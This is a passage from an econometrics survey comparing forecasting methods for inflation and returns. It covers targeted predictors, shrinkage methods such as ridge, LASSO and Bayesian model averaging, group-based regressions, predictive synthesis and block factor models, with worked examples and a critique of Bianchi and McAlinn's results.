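One remedy is to discard irrelevant predictors before extracting the components. Bai and Ng (2006), in *Forecasting Economic Time Series Using Targeted Predictors*, try two methods. Hard thresholding regresses the target on its own past values and one predictor at a time, and keeps the predictor if its t-statistic is large enough. Soft thresholding uses the elastic net to rank the predictors jointly and keeps the first 30. The table shows mean squared errors for US inflation from 1970 to 2000, relative to an autoregression.

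| Months ahead | All 132 predictors | Hard threshold of 1.65 | First 30 by elastic net | Five best, used directly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.987 | 0.936 | 0.959 | 0.988 |
| 6 | 0.653 | 0.667 | 0.631 | 0.667 |
| 12 | 0.596 | 0.645 | 0.590 | 0.597 |
| 24 | 0.492 | 0.535 | 0.470 | 0.666 |

Hard thresholding improved forecasts one month ahead but worsened them at every longer horizon. It tests each predictor separately, so it can keep many versions of the same one, and the predictors it selected most often one month ahead included several interest rates. Soft thresholding did better than using all the predictors at every horizon, but by only 1% to 4%, and that gain depends on the elastic net's ridge penalty. With the heaviest of the three penalties tested, the twelve-month figure rose to 0.620. Adding the squares of the predictors to the candidates reduced the twelve-month figure to 0.531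 but raised the 24-month figure to 0.602.

The last column shows forecasts that use the five best predictors instead of components. Two years ahead, these were much less accurate than forecasts using components from 30 predictors, so selecting good predictors didn't remove the benefit of averaging out their noise.

Huang, Jiang and colleagues proposed scaled principal components in 2022. Their method keeps every predictor but multiplies each one by its slope from a regression of the target on that predictor alone. A useless predictor therefore shrinks towards zero and hardly affects the components. *Supervised Dynamic PCA* (2023) extends the idea to past values of the predictors. On monthly American data, this extension forecast better than most of the methods it was compared with, which included ordinary and scaled components.

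Neither targeting nor scaling solves the interest-rate problem. Both rates are related to the target, so a threshold either keeps both or drops at least one and loses the spread. Scaling multiplies them by slopes of equal size and opposite sign, which leaves the level as the first component.

The first component of partial least squares weights each predictor by its covariance with the target, so the two rates get opposite weights and the component is the spread. But these covariances are hard to estimate. Suppose the spread explains a tenth of the target's variance. With all variables standardized, the true covariances are 0.05 and −0.05, and over 300 independent months each estimate has a standard error of about 0.058. The two errors are almost identical because the rates move together. If both estimates are 0.058 too high, the weights become 0.108 and 0.008, and the component is almost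 entirely the long rate.

Bryan Kelly and Seth Pruitt developed a related method, the three-pass regression filter. In its simplest form, the first pass regresses each predictor on the target over time. For each month, the second pass regresses the predictors' values on the slopes from the first pass to estimate that month's factor. The third regresses the target on the estimated factor. With standardized predictors and no intercepts in the first two passes, this is partial least squares. An intercept in the second pass removes movements common to all the predictors. In the example, this leaves exactly the spread, although having only two predictors makes that unusually easy.

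### Every method on one scale

Ten years after their work on components, Stock and Watson (2012), in *Generalized Shrinkage Methods for Forecasting Using Many Predictors*, showed that many of these methods do the same thing to different degrees. If the predictors are uncorrelated and standardized, as principal components can be, the forecast is approximately

Σ_j ψ_j B_j f_j

where f_j is predictor j, B_j its least-squares coefficient and ψ_j a multiplier, normally between zero and one. For Bayesian model averaging and several other methods, the multiplier depends only on the coefficient's t-statistic. Stock and Watson prove that this describes what the calculations do even when the assumptions behind them are false, for example when the errors aren't normal.

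Suppose four components, ordered by variance, have least-squares coefficients of 0.50, 0.20, 0.10 and 0.05. With 100 observations and an error variance of one, each coefficient has a standard error of 0.10, so the t-statistics are 5, 2, 1 and 0.5.

| Method | What it does | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least squares | Nothing | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Average of four one-predictor regressions | Multiplies by 1/4 | 0.125 | 0.05 | 0.025 | 0.0125 |
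| Ridge, λ = 25 | Multiplies by 0.8 | 0.40 | 0.16 | 0.08 | 0.04 |
| LASSO, threshold 0.10 | Subtracts 0.10, stops at zero | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0 | 0 |
| Bayesian model averaging | Multiplies by inclusion probability and 0.8 | 0.40 | 0.11 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Component regression | Keeps the first two | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0 | 0 |

The Bayesian model averaging results in the table use a prior inclusion probability of one half for each predictor and a g-prior with φ = 4, which gives the factor of 0.8. The posterior inclusion probabilities are almost 1, 0.69, 0.40 and 0.33, so the method shrinks weak coefficients much more than strong ones but never sets them to zero.

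Component regression is the only method in the table that selects components by their variance. It does well here because the coefficients happen to fall in the same order as the variances, so the first two components contain 96% of the predictable variation. If the order of the coefficients were reversed, component regression would keep the components with coefficients of 0.05 and 0.10, which contain only 4% of the predictable variation. The other methods would give the same results in reverse order.

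Averaging one-predictor regressions seems to shrink a coefficient of five standard errors far too much, but signals in stock returns are far weaker. If every true coefficient is 0.3 standard errors, as in the earlier LASSO example, the best common multiplier is 0.09/1.09, or 0.083. Averaging twelve one-predictor regressions multiplies each coefficient by 1/12, which is also 0.083. Huang and Lee averaged twelve in their equity premium test. Their predictors were correlated, so the match is only approximate, but it suggests why this crude method did well.

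Stock and Watson also cover pretesting, which keeps a coefficient only if its t-statistic exceeds a cutoff. Bagging repeats the pretest on many artificial samples and averages the results, which makes the cutoff gradual. With a cutoff of 1.96, pretesting drops a coefficient whose t-statistic is 1 and leaves a coefficient whose t-statistic is 2 unchanged. Bagging multiplies the first by 0.42 and the second by 0.72.

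### When the predictors are correlated

Ridge and the plain average no longer shrink everything equally once the predictors are correlated. De Mol, Giannone and Reichlin (2008), in *Forecasting using a large number of predictors*, show that ridge multiplies the contribution of component j by

d_j / (d_j + λ/T)

so it shrinks components with a small variance the most. Averaging N one-predictor regressions multiplies it by d_j/N, the component's share of the variance. Each separate regression ignores the other predictors, so a movement that many of them share counts many times. The table gives the multipliers for 100 predictors that all have a correlation of 0.5 with each other.

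| Method | First component | Each of the other 99 |
|---|---|---|
| Least squares | 1 | 1 |
| Ridge, λ = 5T | 0.91 | 0.09 |
| Average of one-predictor regressions | 0.505 | 0.005 |
| Regression on one component | 1 | 0 |

With strongly correlated predictors, ridge is a gradual version of component regression and shares its weakness of suppressing useful components that have little variance. The plain average is close to a regression on one component with the coefficient cut in half. It also uses the same weighted sum of predictors as partial least squares, but fixes the coefficient on that sum at 1/N instead of estimating it.

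LASSO and Bayesian model averaging have no such simple rule when predictors are correlated. LASSO selects individual series when applied to the original data and components when applied to their principal components, and the two forecasts generally differ. De Mol and colleagues note that LASSO on the components can keep a low-variance component if it predicts the target well, which neither principal component regression nor ridge can do reliably.

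De Mol and colleagues also prove that ridge approaches the best possible forecast, even with more predictors than observations, if the data have a factor structure and the penalty grows fast enough with the numbers of both. The penalty has to grow because each new predictor adds another measure of the same factors, so each predictor needs a smaller coefficient.

### Do the later components help?

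Stock and Watson (2012) test whether components beyond the first five improve forecasts. They forecast 143 quarterly US series from 1985 to 2008, using the latest 100 quarters of data at each date. The benchmark is a least-squares regression on the first five components, while the competing methods use 50 components and shrink their coefficients. The table shows median RMSEs relative to the benchmark, so a value above one means the forecasts were less accurate than the benchmark's.

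| Method | All series, 1 quarter | All series, 4 quarters | Prices, 4 quarters | Stock prices, 4 quarters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoregression | 1.007 | 0.980 | 0.973 | 0.967 |
| Least squares on 50 components | 1.110 | 1.066 | 1.100 | 0.957 |
| Pretest | 1.048 | 1.048 | 1.035 | 0.968 |
| Bagging | 1.022 | 1.016 | 0.998 | 0.967 |
| Bayesian model averaging | 1.014 | 1.014 | 0.991 | 0.958 |

None of the shrinkage methods improved on five principal components for the typical series. Components were most useful for unemployment, where the autoregression's median RMSE was 14% higher one quarter ahead and 22% higher four quarters ahead. For prices, the autoregression was at least as good as every other method. The stock-price results cover only five closely related series. Least squares on 50 components without shrinkage had the lowest error there, a result so implausible that the differences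 between methods are probably luck.

The test puts shrinkage at a slight disadvantage, because 100 quarters is little data for estimating 50 coefficients and choosing the right amount of shrinkage. When Stock and Watson used cross-validation on the whole sample instead, the median ratios were slightly below one. They argue that the true ratio lies between the two results, very close to one. Their comparison doesn't include LASSO, ridge or the plain average.

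The estimated multipliers differ greatly by target. For total employment, the methods gave substantial weight only to components with t-statistics above about 3.2, mostly the first few. For the S&P 500, all methods except the pretest multiplied most components by 0.1 to 0.2, as one would expect if many components had very weak signals. But this didn't improve the forecasts, whose RMSEs one quarter ahead were 2% to 3% higher than those of forecasts from five components.

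### How similar are the forecasts?

De Mol and colleagues compare principal components with ridge and LASSO applied to the original series. They forecast industrial production and annual consumer price inflation twelve months ahead. With 131 monthly series and ten-year windows, they have more predictors than observations, so ordinary least squares is impossible. The table shows mean squared errors relative to a random walk, which for inflation is the no-change forecast.

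| Method | Production, 1971–1984 | Production, 1985–2002 | Inflation, 1971–1984 | Inflation, 1985–2002 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 components | 0.45 | 1.13 | 0.40 | 1.28 |
| 10 components | 0.34 | 1.13 | 0.48 | 1.71 |
| 50 components | 0.70 | 1.60 | 0.89 | 2.47 |
| Ridge, moderate penalty | 0.40 | 1.03 | 0.51 | 1.11 |
| LASSO, 10 predictors | 0.44 | 1.07 | 0.48 | 1.14 |

With suitable settings, all three methods did very well before 1985 and worse than the random walk afterwards, so the period mattered much more than the choice of method. Ridge did less badly than principal components in the second period, and for inflation its heaviest penalties beat the no-change forecast by about 5%. They did so by almost ignoring the predictors. Lighter penalties had worked well until then, so a forecaster in 1985 had little reason to choose such heavy ones.

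The forecasts were also similar. At the best settings, ridge forecasts had a correlation above 0.9 with the ten-component forecasts for both production and inflation. For LASSO with ten predictors, the correlation was 0.85, but the manuscript prints identical LASSO correlations for the two targets at every setting, so one set is probably a copying error. Ten well-chosen series can evidently substitute for the main components when the data are this correlated.

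De Mol and colleagues found that LASSO selected different series at the start and end of the test period, though generally from the same economic categories.

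## Does it help to fit a separate model to each group of predictors?

If a predictor's economic category matters more than the particular series, a forecaster can fit one small regression to each category and then combine the forecasts. Bianchi and McAlinn sort the FRED-MD series into eight groups: output and income, the labour market, consumption, orders and inventories, money and credit, interest and exchange rates, prices, and the stock market. For industry returns, they use eight groups of company ratios, such as valuation and profitability, and two groups of market-wide and macroeconomic variables. A clustering algorithm can also do the sorting, by grouping series that move together.

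Evgeniou, Guecioueur and Prieto (2021) group firms instead of predictors. In *Uncovering sparsity and heterogeneity in firm-level return predictability using machine learning*, they fit a separate return regression to each industry or statistical cluster of firms. Out of sample, these regressions did better than a single regression with the same type of penalty fitted to all firms. They group firms because the same predictor may work differently in different industries. This adds coefficients, whereas grouping predictors reduces the number of coefficients in each regression.

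### What grouping gains and loses

A regression on a group of ten predictors has much less estimation error than one on a hundred. The group forecasts also use different information, so their errors can partly cancel. The weights are easy to interpret because they show how much each group, such as prices or the labour market, contributes to the combined forecast. And because thirty labour-market series produce only one forecast, their number alone doesn't give them more weight than a single oil price.

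The main drawback is that each regression omits the predictors in every other group. Suppose the target depends on wage growth minus price growth, plus hours worked. All three predictors have a variance of one, wages and prices have a correlation of 0.9, and hours are unrelated to either. In a labour-market regression on wages and hours, the coefficient on wages is 0.1 instead of 1, while the coefficient on hours is correct. In a regression on prices alone, the coefficient is −0.1 instead of −1. The best linear combination of the two forecasts captures only 87% of the predictable variance, because it can scale the labour-market forecast up or down but can't give wages more weight relative to hours.

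Losing 13% of the predictable variance may be worthwhile if it avoids estimating a hundred coefficients at once. But the loss depends on how the predictors are grouped. Moving wages into the prices group would remove it completely, and either choice is economically reasonable. Groups also overlap in what they measure. Employment and output both follow the business cycle, so forecasts based on them often share errors, and averaging those forecasts helps less.

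### A moving regression for each group

Bianchi and McAlinn's method, decouple-recouple synthesis (DRS), begins with a dynamic linear model for each group j:

y(t+1) = b_j(t+1)′x_j(t) + e_j(t+1)

b_j(t+1) = b_j(t) + u_j(t+1)

The second equation lets the coefficients follow a random walk. A discount factor δ controls how far they can move, like the forgetting factor for the coefficients in dynamic model averaging. Before each new observation, the method divides the variance of the estimated coefficients by δ, so δ = 0.95 raises it by about 5%. With δ = 1 the coefficients are constant. Another discount factor lets the error variance change over time, so the forecast distributions can widen in turbulent periods.

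Bianchi and McAlinn set the two factors to 0.95 and 0.99, but their main text and appendix differ on which one applies to the coefficients. This matters because a factor of 0.95 discards old monthly data much faster than 0.99.

### The synthesis formula

Each group regression produces a predictive density, h_j. To treat these densities as data and apply Bayes' rule, the forecaster would need a probability for every possible set of densities given every possible outcome, which nobody can specify. Bayesian predictive synthesis, which McAlinn and West (2016) extended to time series in *Dynamic Bayesian Predictive Synthesis in Time Series Forecasting*, requires the forecaster to specify much less.

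The idea is easiest to see with one model and one event. Suppose a model gives a 50% probability that inflation will exceed 3%. The forecaster believes that the true probability would be 80% if the model's figure were 100%, and 10% if the model's figure were zero. The forecaster's own probability is then 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.45. For J models and whole densities, this becomes

p(y) = ∫ α(y | x) h_1(x_1) … h_J(x_J) dx

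Here x_j is a single value that model j might have forecast. The synthesis function α(y | x) is the density the forecaster would assign to y if the models had forecast exactly x_1 to x_J. The integral averages this density over the models' forecast distributions.

Economists used the formula for several years without a published proof for more than one model. Masuda and Irie (2024) supply two proofs in *On the Proofs of the Predictive Synthesis Formula*. They stress that drawing each x_j independently doesn't mean assuming the models are independent. The synthesis function can account for overlap between models, for instance by splitting one weight between two that usually agree.

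The theory does not specify the form of α. If α sets y equal to x_j with a fixed probability w_j, the formula gives the mixture Σ w_j h_j, so McAlinn and West describe Bayesian model averaging and optimal pools as special cases. *Predictive Density Combination Using a Tree-Based Synthesis Function* (2023) uses regression trees for α, and *Dynamic Bayesian regression quantile synthesis for forecasting outlook-at-risk* (2026) adapts the method to quantiles. *Outcome-dependent density combination by mixture Bayesian predictive synthesis* (2026) uses mixtures and adds a version that corrects each model's bias. Because α can take so many forms, the formula's logical consistency is no evidence that a particular choice will forecast well.

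### Recoupling with an intercept and free coefficients

Bianchi and McAlinn follow McAlinn and West in choosing a linear regression for α:

y(t) = θ_0(t) + θ_1(t)x_1(t) + … + θ_J(t)x_J(t) + ν(t)

The intercept and the J coefficients follow random walks with their own discount factor. If group j's density has mean h_j and variance H_j, and the coefficients are known, the combined forecast has mean θ_0 + Σ θ_j h_j and variance v + Σ θ_j²H_j, where v is the variance of ν. Unlike the variance of a mixture, this variance doesn't increase when the groups' means disagree.

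The coefficients can be negative and needn't sum to one. Bianchi and McAlinn defend this by pointing to the case where every model forecasts too high. Suppose three groups forecast inflation of 2.6%, 3.0% and 3.4%, and the outcome is 2.0%. The next month, all three forecasts and the outcome are one percentage point higher. The last column of the table shows how much random noise each combination passes on if each group forecast has independent noise with a variance of one.

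| Combination | Month 1 (outcome 2.0) | Month 2 (outcome 3.0) | Variance from noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 3.0 | 4.0 | 0.33 |
| All weight on the lowest forecast | 2.6 | 3.6 | 1.00 |
| Weights of 2/9 each | 2.0 | 2.7 | 0.15 |
| Weights of 1.75, 0 and −0.75 | 2.0 | 3.0 | 3.63 |
| Equal weights and an intercept of −1 | 2.0 | 3.0 | 0.33 |

Nonnegative weights that sum to one can't produce a forecast below 2.6% in the first month. A negative weight can remove the bias in both months, but it multiplies the noise. The intercept also removes the bias, and the only noise it adds is its own estimation error.

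Bianchi and McAlinn argue more generally that small models have low variance and that recoupling can estimate and correct their bias. This works well when the bias is constant or changes slowly, but omitting a predictor usually causes an error that moves with that predictor from month to month. If a group regression has its own intercept, the intercept already absorbs the omitted predictor's average effect, which leaves the monthly movement to correct. Recoupling can do this only if another group's forecast contains the same movement. In the wage example, recoupling recovered only part of the movement.

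### The two-step simulation

The forecaster doesn't know the coefficients θ or the values x_j, and no formula gives their joint distribution, so DRS uses a Gibbs sampler to draw each in turn. Given trial values of x_j for all past months, recoupling is a regression with known predictors and coefficients that change over time. The sampler works forward through the data to update the coefficients, then backward to draw a complete path for the coefficients and error variances. Given that path, it draws new values of x_j for each month, using both the group forecasts and the actual outcome.

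Suppose two groups forecast 2% and 3%, each with a variance of 0.25, and v is 0.125. Both coefficients are 0.5 and the intercept is zero, so the combined forecast is 2.5%. If the outcome is 3%, the sampler centres the new draws on 2.25% and 3.25%. These shifts account for half of the miss, and ν accounts for the rest. The two draws are also negatively correlated, because the more of the miss one accounts for, the less is left for the other.

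Repeating both steps many times gives a large sample of possible coefficients. For each one, the method simulates a random step to the next month, draws a value from each group's new density and then draws the outcome. These simulated outcomes form the forecast density. The whole simulation has to run again every month, and Bernaciak and Griffin (2022), in *A loss discounting framework for model averaging and selection in time series*, note that synthesis can require a lot of computation.

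To forecast three months ahead, DRS runs a separate recoupling regression on the groups' three-month forecasts. Bianchi and McAlinn cite McAlinn and West's finding that this is significantly more accurate than simulating the one-month regression forward, since the groups that forecast well at short horizons may not do so at longer ones.

### What the flexibility costs

Equal weights require no estimation, but recoupling eight groups means estimating nine coefficients. If the best coefficients are constant and give an error variance of σ², estimating them with a discount factor δ adds roughly σ²(1 − δ)/(1 + δ) per coefficient to the expected squared error. The estimates are then as precise as those from an ordinary regression on 39 months of data when δ = 0.95, or 199 months when δ = 0.99.

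| Combination | Coefficients | Added error, δ = 0.95 | Added error, δ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Equal weights and an intercept | 1 | 0.03σ² | 0.005σ² |
| Eight groups and an intercept | 9 | 0.23σ² | 0.05σ² |
| Ten groups and an intercept | 11 | 0.28σ² | 0.06σ² |

With eight groups and a discount factor of δ = 0.95, recoupling beats equal weights only if the best coefficients would reduce the squared error by more than about 19%. With δ = 0.99, the threshold is about 4%. Such gains are plausible for annual inflation, where biases can last for years, but not for a single month's stock return, of which even good predictors explain about 1%. If the best coefficients change, though, a lower δ helps the estimates keep up.

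A prior could reduce estimation error by pulling the coefficients towards equal weights. For inflation, Bianchi and McAlinn centre the initial prior on an intercept of zero and a weight of 1/8 for each group. But the prior's standard deviation is about one, eight times the weight itself, so it pulls DRS only weakly towards equal weights, and discounting weakens that pull over time. For industry returns, they centre the prior on zero.

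Equal weights with a moving intercept would be a useful comparison, because they could correct a shared bias with about a ninth as much to estimate. Bianchi and McAlinn compare DRS only with plain equal weights, so their tests don't show how much of the benefit comes from the intercept and how much from the flexible coefficients.

*Sequential Bayesian Predictive Synthesis* (2023) re-examines forecasts of US inflation and reports that they were better when the discount factors were adjusted to the data than when they were fixed, especially from 2020 to 2022.

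### Penalties for whole groups

A forecaster can also use groups within a single regression. The group LASSO penalizes the length of each group's coefficient vector, which is the square root of the sum of its squared coefficients. It therefore keeps or drops whole groups. The sparse-group LASSO combines this with the ordinary LASSO penalty:

λ [m Σ_i |b_i| + (1 − m) Σ_g √(Σ_{i in g} b_i²)]

Here m lies between zero and one. Setting m = 1 gives the ordinary LASSO, and m = 0 gives the group LASSO. For values in between, the method can drop whole groups and also individual predictors within the groups it keeps.

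The table shows what each penalty does to two groups of three uncorrelated predictors. It uses the LASSO threshold of 0.10 from the earlier example and m = 0.5 for the sparse-group version.

| Method | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Least squares | 0.20, 0.15, 0.03 | 0.09, 0.08, 0.07 |
| LASSO | 0.10, 0.05, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |
| Group LASSO | 0.12, 0.09, 0.02 | 0.03, 0.02, 0.02 |
| Sparse-group LASSO | 0.11, 0.07, 0 | 0.003, 0.002, 0.001 |

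LASSO drops all of group B because no single coefficient exceeds the threshold, while the group LASSO keeps all three because their combined size does. This can help when many predictors in a group each have a weak signal, but it also favours large groups, because their noise adds up in the same way. A common remedy is to multiply each group's penalty by the square root of the number of predictors in the group.

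These methods estimate all the coefficients jointly, unlike separate group regressions, so they could give wages and prices the right coefficients in the wage example. But they can still drop an entire category, which DRS never does.

*Machine Learning Time Series Regressions with an Application to Nowcasting* (Babii, Ghysels and Striaukas, 2020) introduced the sparse-group LASSO for time series with many predictors and tested it on nowcasting, which means estimating current economic growth before the official figure appears. The penalized regressions did better than dynamic factor models. Each group consisted of the recent values of one predictor, and the penalty determined which predictors to use and how to weight their lags, so the study doesn't test grouping by economic category. *Factor-Augmented Machine Learning Panel Regressions* (2026) adds common factors to the sparse-group LASSO,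 so that the model can use both a few strong predictors and a broad shared movement.

### Factors within blocks

Principal components can also respect the groups, which this literature calls blocks. Moench, Ng and Potter (2009), in *Dynamic Hierarchical Factor Models*, assume that each series follows a factor for its block, and that each block's factor partly follows a factor for the whole economy:

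x_i(t) = λ_i G_b(t) + e_i(t)

G_b(t) = γ_b F(t) + u_b(t)

Some blocks also have sub-blocks, such as the separate employment surveys of employers and households. Moench and colleagues estimate all the levels together using 445 monthly US series on real activity from 1992 to 2011. The table shows how much of the variance of a typical series comes from each level.

| Series | Whole economy | Block | Sub-block | Series alone |
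|---|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial production | 16% | 4% | 3% | 77% |
| Survey of employers | 1% | 12% | 21% | 65% |
| Survey of households | 0.3% | 3% | 11% | 86% |
| Housing | 1% | 7% | None | 92% |
| Manufacturing surveys | 3% | 10% | None | 87% |

Outside industrial production, most of the shared movement is specific to a block or sub-block. Because employment accounts for 174 of the 445 series, movement specific to employment can appear in ordinary principal components as if it were economy-wide. The first ordinary component had large spikes in 1996, which Moench and colleagues link to the effect of that January's government shutdown on the employment data. Their common factor had no such spikes. After they removed the common factor from the second ordinary component, one factor from the survey of employers explained 55% of what was left.

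Taking a component from each block would also have avoided the problem in Boivin and Ng's simulation, where adding forty series for one factor pulled a single component away from the other factor. In *Dynamic factors in the presence of blocks* (2011), Hallin and Liška separate movements that all blocks share from those specific to some of them. *The Dynamic, the Static, and the Weak* (2024) explains that a factor can be strong in a small block but weak in the whole dataset, so a method that ranks factors by their overall variance may miss it.

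*Benchmarking Econometric and Machine Learning Methodologies in Nowcasting* (2022) tests forecasts, which Moench and colleagues don't. Its dynamic factor model did significantly worse with one global block than with an established set of separate blocks. This supports using economic categories, though for nowcasts rather than forecasts of inflation or returns months ahead.

Like ordinary principal components, block factors are estimated without using the target, a weakness that group regressions avoid. The forecaster also has to choose the blocks and often the number of factors in each. *FARS* (2025) describes a program for such models that leaves both choices to the user.

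### Equal weights within and then across groups

The simplest way to use groups needs no estimated weights. The forecaster runs a separate regression on each predictor, averages the forecasts within each group, and then averages the group averages. With J groups, each forecast in a group of N_j predictors gets a weight of 1/(J × N_j).

With thirty labour-market series and one oil price, a plain average of the forecasts gives the labour market 97% of the weight, while the two-stage average gives each group half. If every forecast has an error variance of one and the oil forecast's errors are uncorrelated with the others, the better method depends on how strongly the labour-market errors are correlated with each other.

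| Correlation between labour-market errors | Error variance, plain average | Error variance, two-stage average |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.03 | 0.26 |
| 0.9 | 0.85 | 0.48 |

If the thirty forecasts have independent errors, giving half the weight to one oil forecast loses much of the benefit of averaging. If they are nearly copies of each other, the two-stage average is much better. Economic series in the same category are often closer to being copies, but common surprises also make errors correlated across groups, which reduces the advantage of the two-stage average.

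Two-stage weighting partly resolves Wright's objection to equal weights, because adding another employment series no longer takes weight from oil. But splitting the labour market into employment and wages would raise its share from a half to two thirds, so the result still depends on how the predictors are grouped. Bianchi and McAlinn test equal weights across groups, but they fit one regression to all the predictors in a group instead of averaging single-predictor forecasts. There does not appear to be a comparable test of the full two-stage average.

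## What happened when all these methods were tested side by side?

Most of the tests so far compared a few methods on one target. Bianchi and McAlinn forecast both inflation and industry returns with equal weights, BMA, LASSO, principal components, separate group regressions and their own method, DRS. DRS had the lowest RMSE in every comparison. But they left out simple forecasts that might have beaten it on returns, and some of the printed results contradict each other.

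The draft dates from March 2018, and RePEc's page tracking citations of Daniele Bianchi's work lists it only as a working paper. *Equivariant online predictions of non-stationary time series* (Takanashi and McAlinn, 2019) cites another 2018 paper by the same pair, *Divide and conquer*, whose subtitle mentions only financial ratios and industry returns. That paper may be a later version of the half of the draft that covers returns.

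### How the two tests worked

The inflation data begin in January 1986. Until June 1993, only the eight group regressions run. The combination methods then train on the groups' forecasts until December 2000. The test covers the 180 months from 2001 to 2015.

To forecast stock returns, Bianchi and McAlinn use ten industries and more than 70 financial ratios, averaged across the companies in each industry. The ratios form eight groups: valuation, profitability, capitalization, financial soundness, solvency, liquidity, efficiency and a mixed group that includes research spending. Another 14 predictors are the same for every industry: six market-wide financial series, such as the variance of daily stock returns, and eight macroeconomic series, such as inflation and building permits. According to one sentence of the draft, the data begin in 1970 and the test starts in July 2000, but the next sentence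 gives a test period that ends before it begins. The draft also gives the number of inflation predictors as 119 in one place and 128 in another.

The methods were not tested on equal terms. Equal weights, BMA and DRS all build on the group regressions, whose coefficients can drift, while LASSO has fixed coefficients estimated on all past data. Bianchi and McAlinn choose the LASSO penalty by leaving out one month at a time and forecasting it from the others. With overlapping annual inflation, this tends to make the penalty too light.

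Principal components are harder to judge because the draft doesn't specify how many components the regression used or whether it included past inflation, as Stock and Watson's version did. The lags in the group regressions are also unclear, since the printed equation gives the target and the predictors the same date.

### Inflation: one good group beats most combinations

The table lists results from lowest to highest one-month RMSE. The log scores are relative to DRS, so a more negative number means a worse density forecast. The last column, explained below, is a check on those scores.

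| Method or group | RMSE, 1 month | RMSE, 3 months | Log score, 1 month | Log score, 3 months | 1-month score implied by RMSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DRS | 0.205 | 0.335 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Prices | 0.222 | 0.358 | −20 | −102 | −14 |
| Labour market | 0.225 | 0.360 | −42 | −226 | −16 |
| Output and income | 0.249 | 0.359 | −40 | −79 | −35 |
| Money and credit | 0.262 | 0.388 | −56 | −122 | −44 |
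| Orders and inventories | 0.272 | 0.364 | −59 | −62 | −51 |
| BMA | 0.272 | 0.364 | −60 | −79 | −51 |
| Equal weights | 0.295 | 0.378 | −89 | −41 | −65 |
| LASSO | 0.335 | 0.399 | −3,785 | −3,804 | −88 |
| Interest and exchange rates | 0.426 | 0.471 | −134 | −78 | −131 |
| Stock market | 0.503 | 0.534 | −171 | −102 | −161 |
| Consumption | 0.734 | 0.744 | −233 | −157 | −229 |
| Principal components | 0.933 | 0.922 | −285 | −203 | −273 |

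In one-month-ahead forecasts, four single groups had a lower RMSE than every standard method. The fifth-best group, orders and inventories, tied with BMA because BMA quickly put nearly all its weight on that group. The prices group alone had an RMSE 18% lower than BMA's.

The draft also prints percentage differences from DRS, but it appears to have swapped the two horizons for the eight groups. The RMSEs imply that the prices group was 8.4% worse than DRS one month ahead and 6.8% worse three months ahead. Equal weights were 43.6% and 12.8% worse. Bianchi and McAlinn report no significance tests for these differences, so it is hard to know how much of the small lead over the prices group is luck.

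Equal weights did badly because three of the eight groups forecast badly. Consumption, the stock market, and interest and exchange rates account for 76% of the groups' combined squared error one month ahead. The RMSE of an average can't exceed the average of the RMSEs, which is 0.246 for the other five groups, so averaging those five would have beaten BMA, LASSO and principal components. It could even have matched DRS. The RMSEs of the eight groups and of their average imply a typical correlation of about 0.6 between the groups' errors. If the five better groups' errors had that correlation, their average would have had an RMSE of about 0.20. Their errors are probably more correlated than that, which would raise the RMSE, and choosing the five now uses hindsight. Still, gaps this large would probably have shown up in the forecasts for the 1990s, and a rule that dropped the worst groups would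 have been a useful addition to the comparison.

### Why LASSO's density score is so poor

The last column of the table gives the log score that each RMSE would imply if every forecast were a normal density of the right width. In that case, a method's average score would be below DRS's by the log of the ratio of their RMSEs. For consumption, the ratio is 3.58 and its log is 1.27, which implies a total shortfall of 229 over 180 months, compared with an actual shortfall of 233. Most of the one-month scores are close to the implied values, so they add little to the RMSEs.

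LASSO is the exception. Its RMSE implies a shortfall of 88, about the same as the actual figure for equal weights, but the reported shortfall is 3,785. A normal density would produce a score that bad if its standard deviation were about 0.05 points, roughly a seventh of LASSO's RMSE. Bianchi and McAlinn attribute the failure to persistent data and erratic selection of predictors. But erratic selection would also increase the RMSE, so it can't explain the gap between 88 and 3,785. The more likely cause is a density that was far too narrow. Bianchi and McAlinn don't explain in the draft how they gave LASSO a density, so this score is weak evidence against LASSO as a forecasting method.

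Three months ahead, the methods rank quite differently by density score than by RMSE. Equal weights had the second-best density score, behind DRS, even though four of the groups had lower RMSEs. The equal-weight forecast is a mixture of eight densities, so it is wide when the groups disagree. That width protects it from the very low scores that a narrow density gets when the outcome falls far outside it. The labour-market group had nearly the same RMSE as output and income, but its density score was almost three times as bad.

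BMA's three-month results are also puzzling. Its RMSE equals that of the orders and inventories group to four decimal places, as it should if BMA gives that group all the weight. Their density scores should then match too, but BMA's is 17 points lower.

### Was DRS forecasting inflation or tracking its current level?

A forecaster predicting annual inflation one month ahead already knows eleven of the twelve monthly price changes, and one predicting three months ahead knows nine. If a method used the known months perfectly but could predict nothing about the new ones, and monthly surprises were independent, its RMSE would be √3, or 1.73, times as large at three months as at one. The actual ratio is 1.63 for DRS, 1.61 for prices and 1.60 for the labour market, but 1.01 for consumption and 0.99 for principal components.

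This suggests that the best methods mostly missed new price changes, while the worst ones misjudged the current level of inflation, which was publicly available. Much of the difference between the methods may come from how well each one tracked that level. A no-change forecast tracks it automatically, but Bianchi and McAlinn don't include one.

How well that forecast would have done depends on m, the standard deviation of monthly price changes. If those changes are independent, the no-change forecast has a one-month RMSE of √2 × m, so DRS beats it only if m is above 0.145 points. A forecast that keeps the eleven known months and adds an average month has an RMSE of m, so DRS beats it only if m is above 0.205 points. The draft doesn't report m or name the price index, and an index that includes food and energy varies much more from month to month than one that leaves them out.

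### Which groups DRS relied on

The synthesis coefficients changed a lot over the test. Money and credit had the largest coefficient before technology stocks crashed in the early 2000s, and a coefficient near zero afterwards. The labour market then became the most important group for most of the period, until prices overtook it around the subprime mortgage crisis. The coefficient on orders and inventories moved in the opposite direction and became strongly negative. A negative weight can remove errors that two forecasts share, so it doesn't mean that the group's forecasts were bad.

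The intercept changed sign after the early-2000s recession and again after the 2008 crisis. Bianchi and McAlinn interpret it as a measure of economic shocks that no group anticipated. It was larger for the three-month forecasts, which suggests that DRS relied more on correcting the groups' shared errors at the longer horizon.

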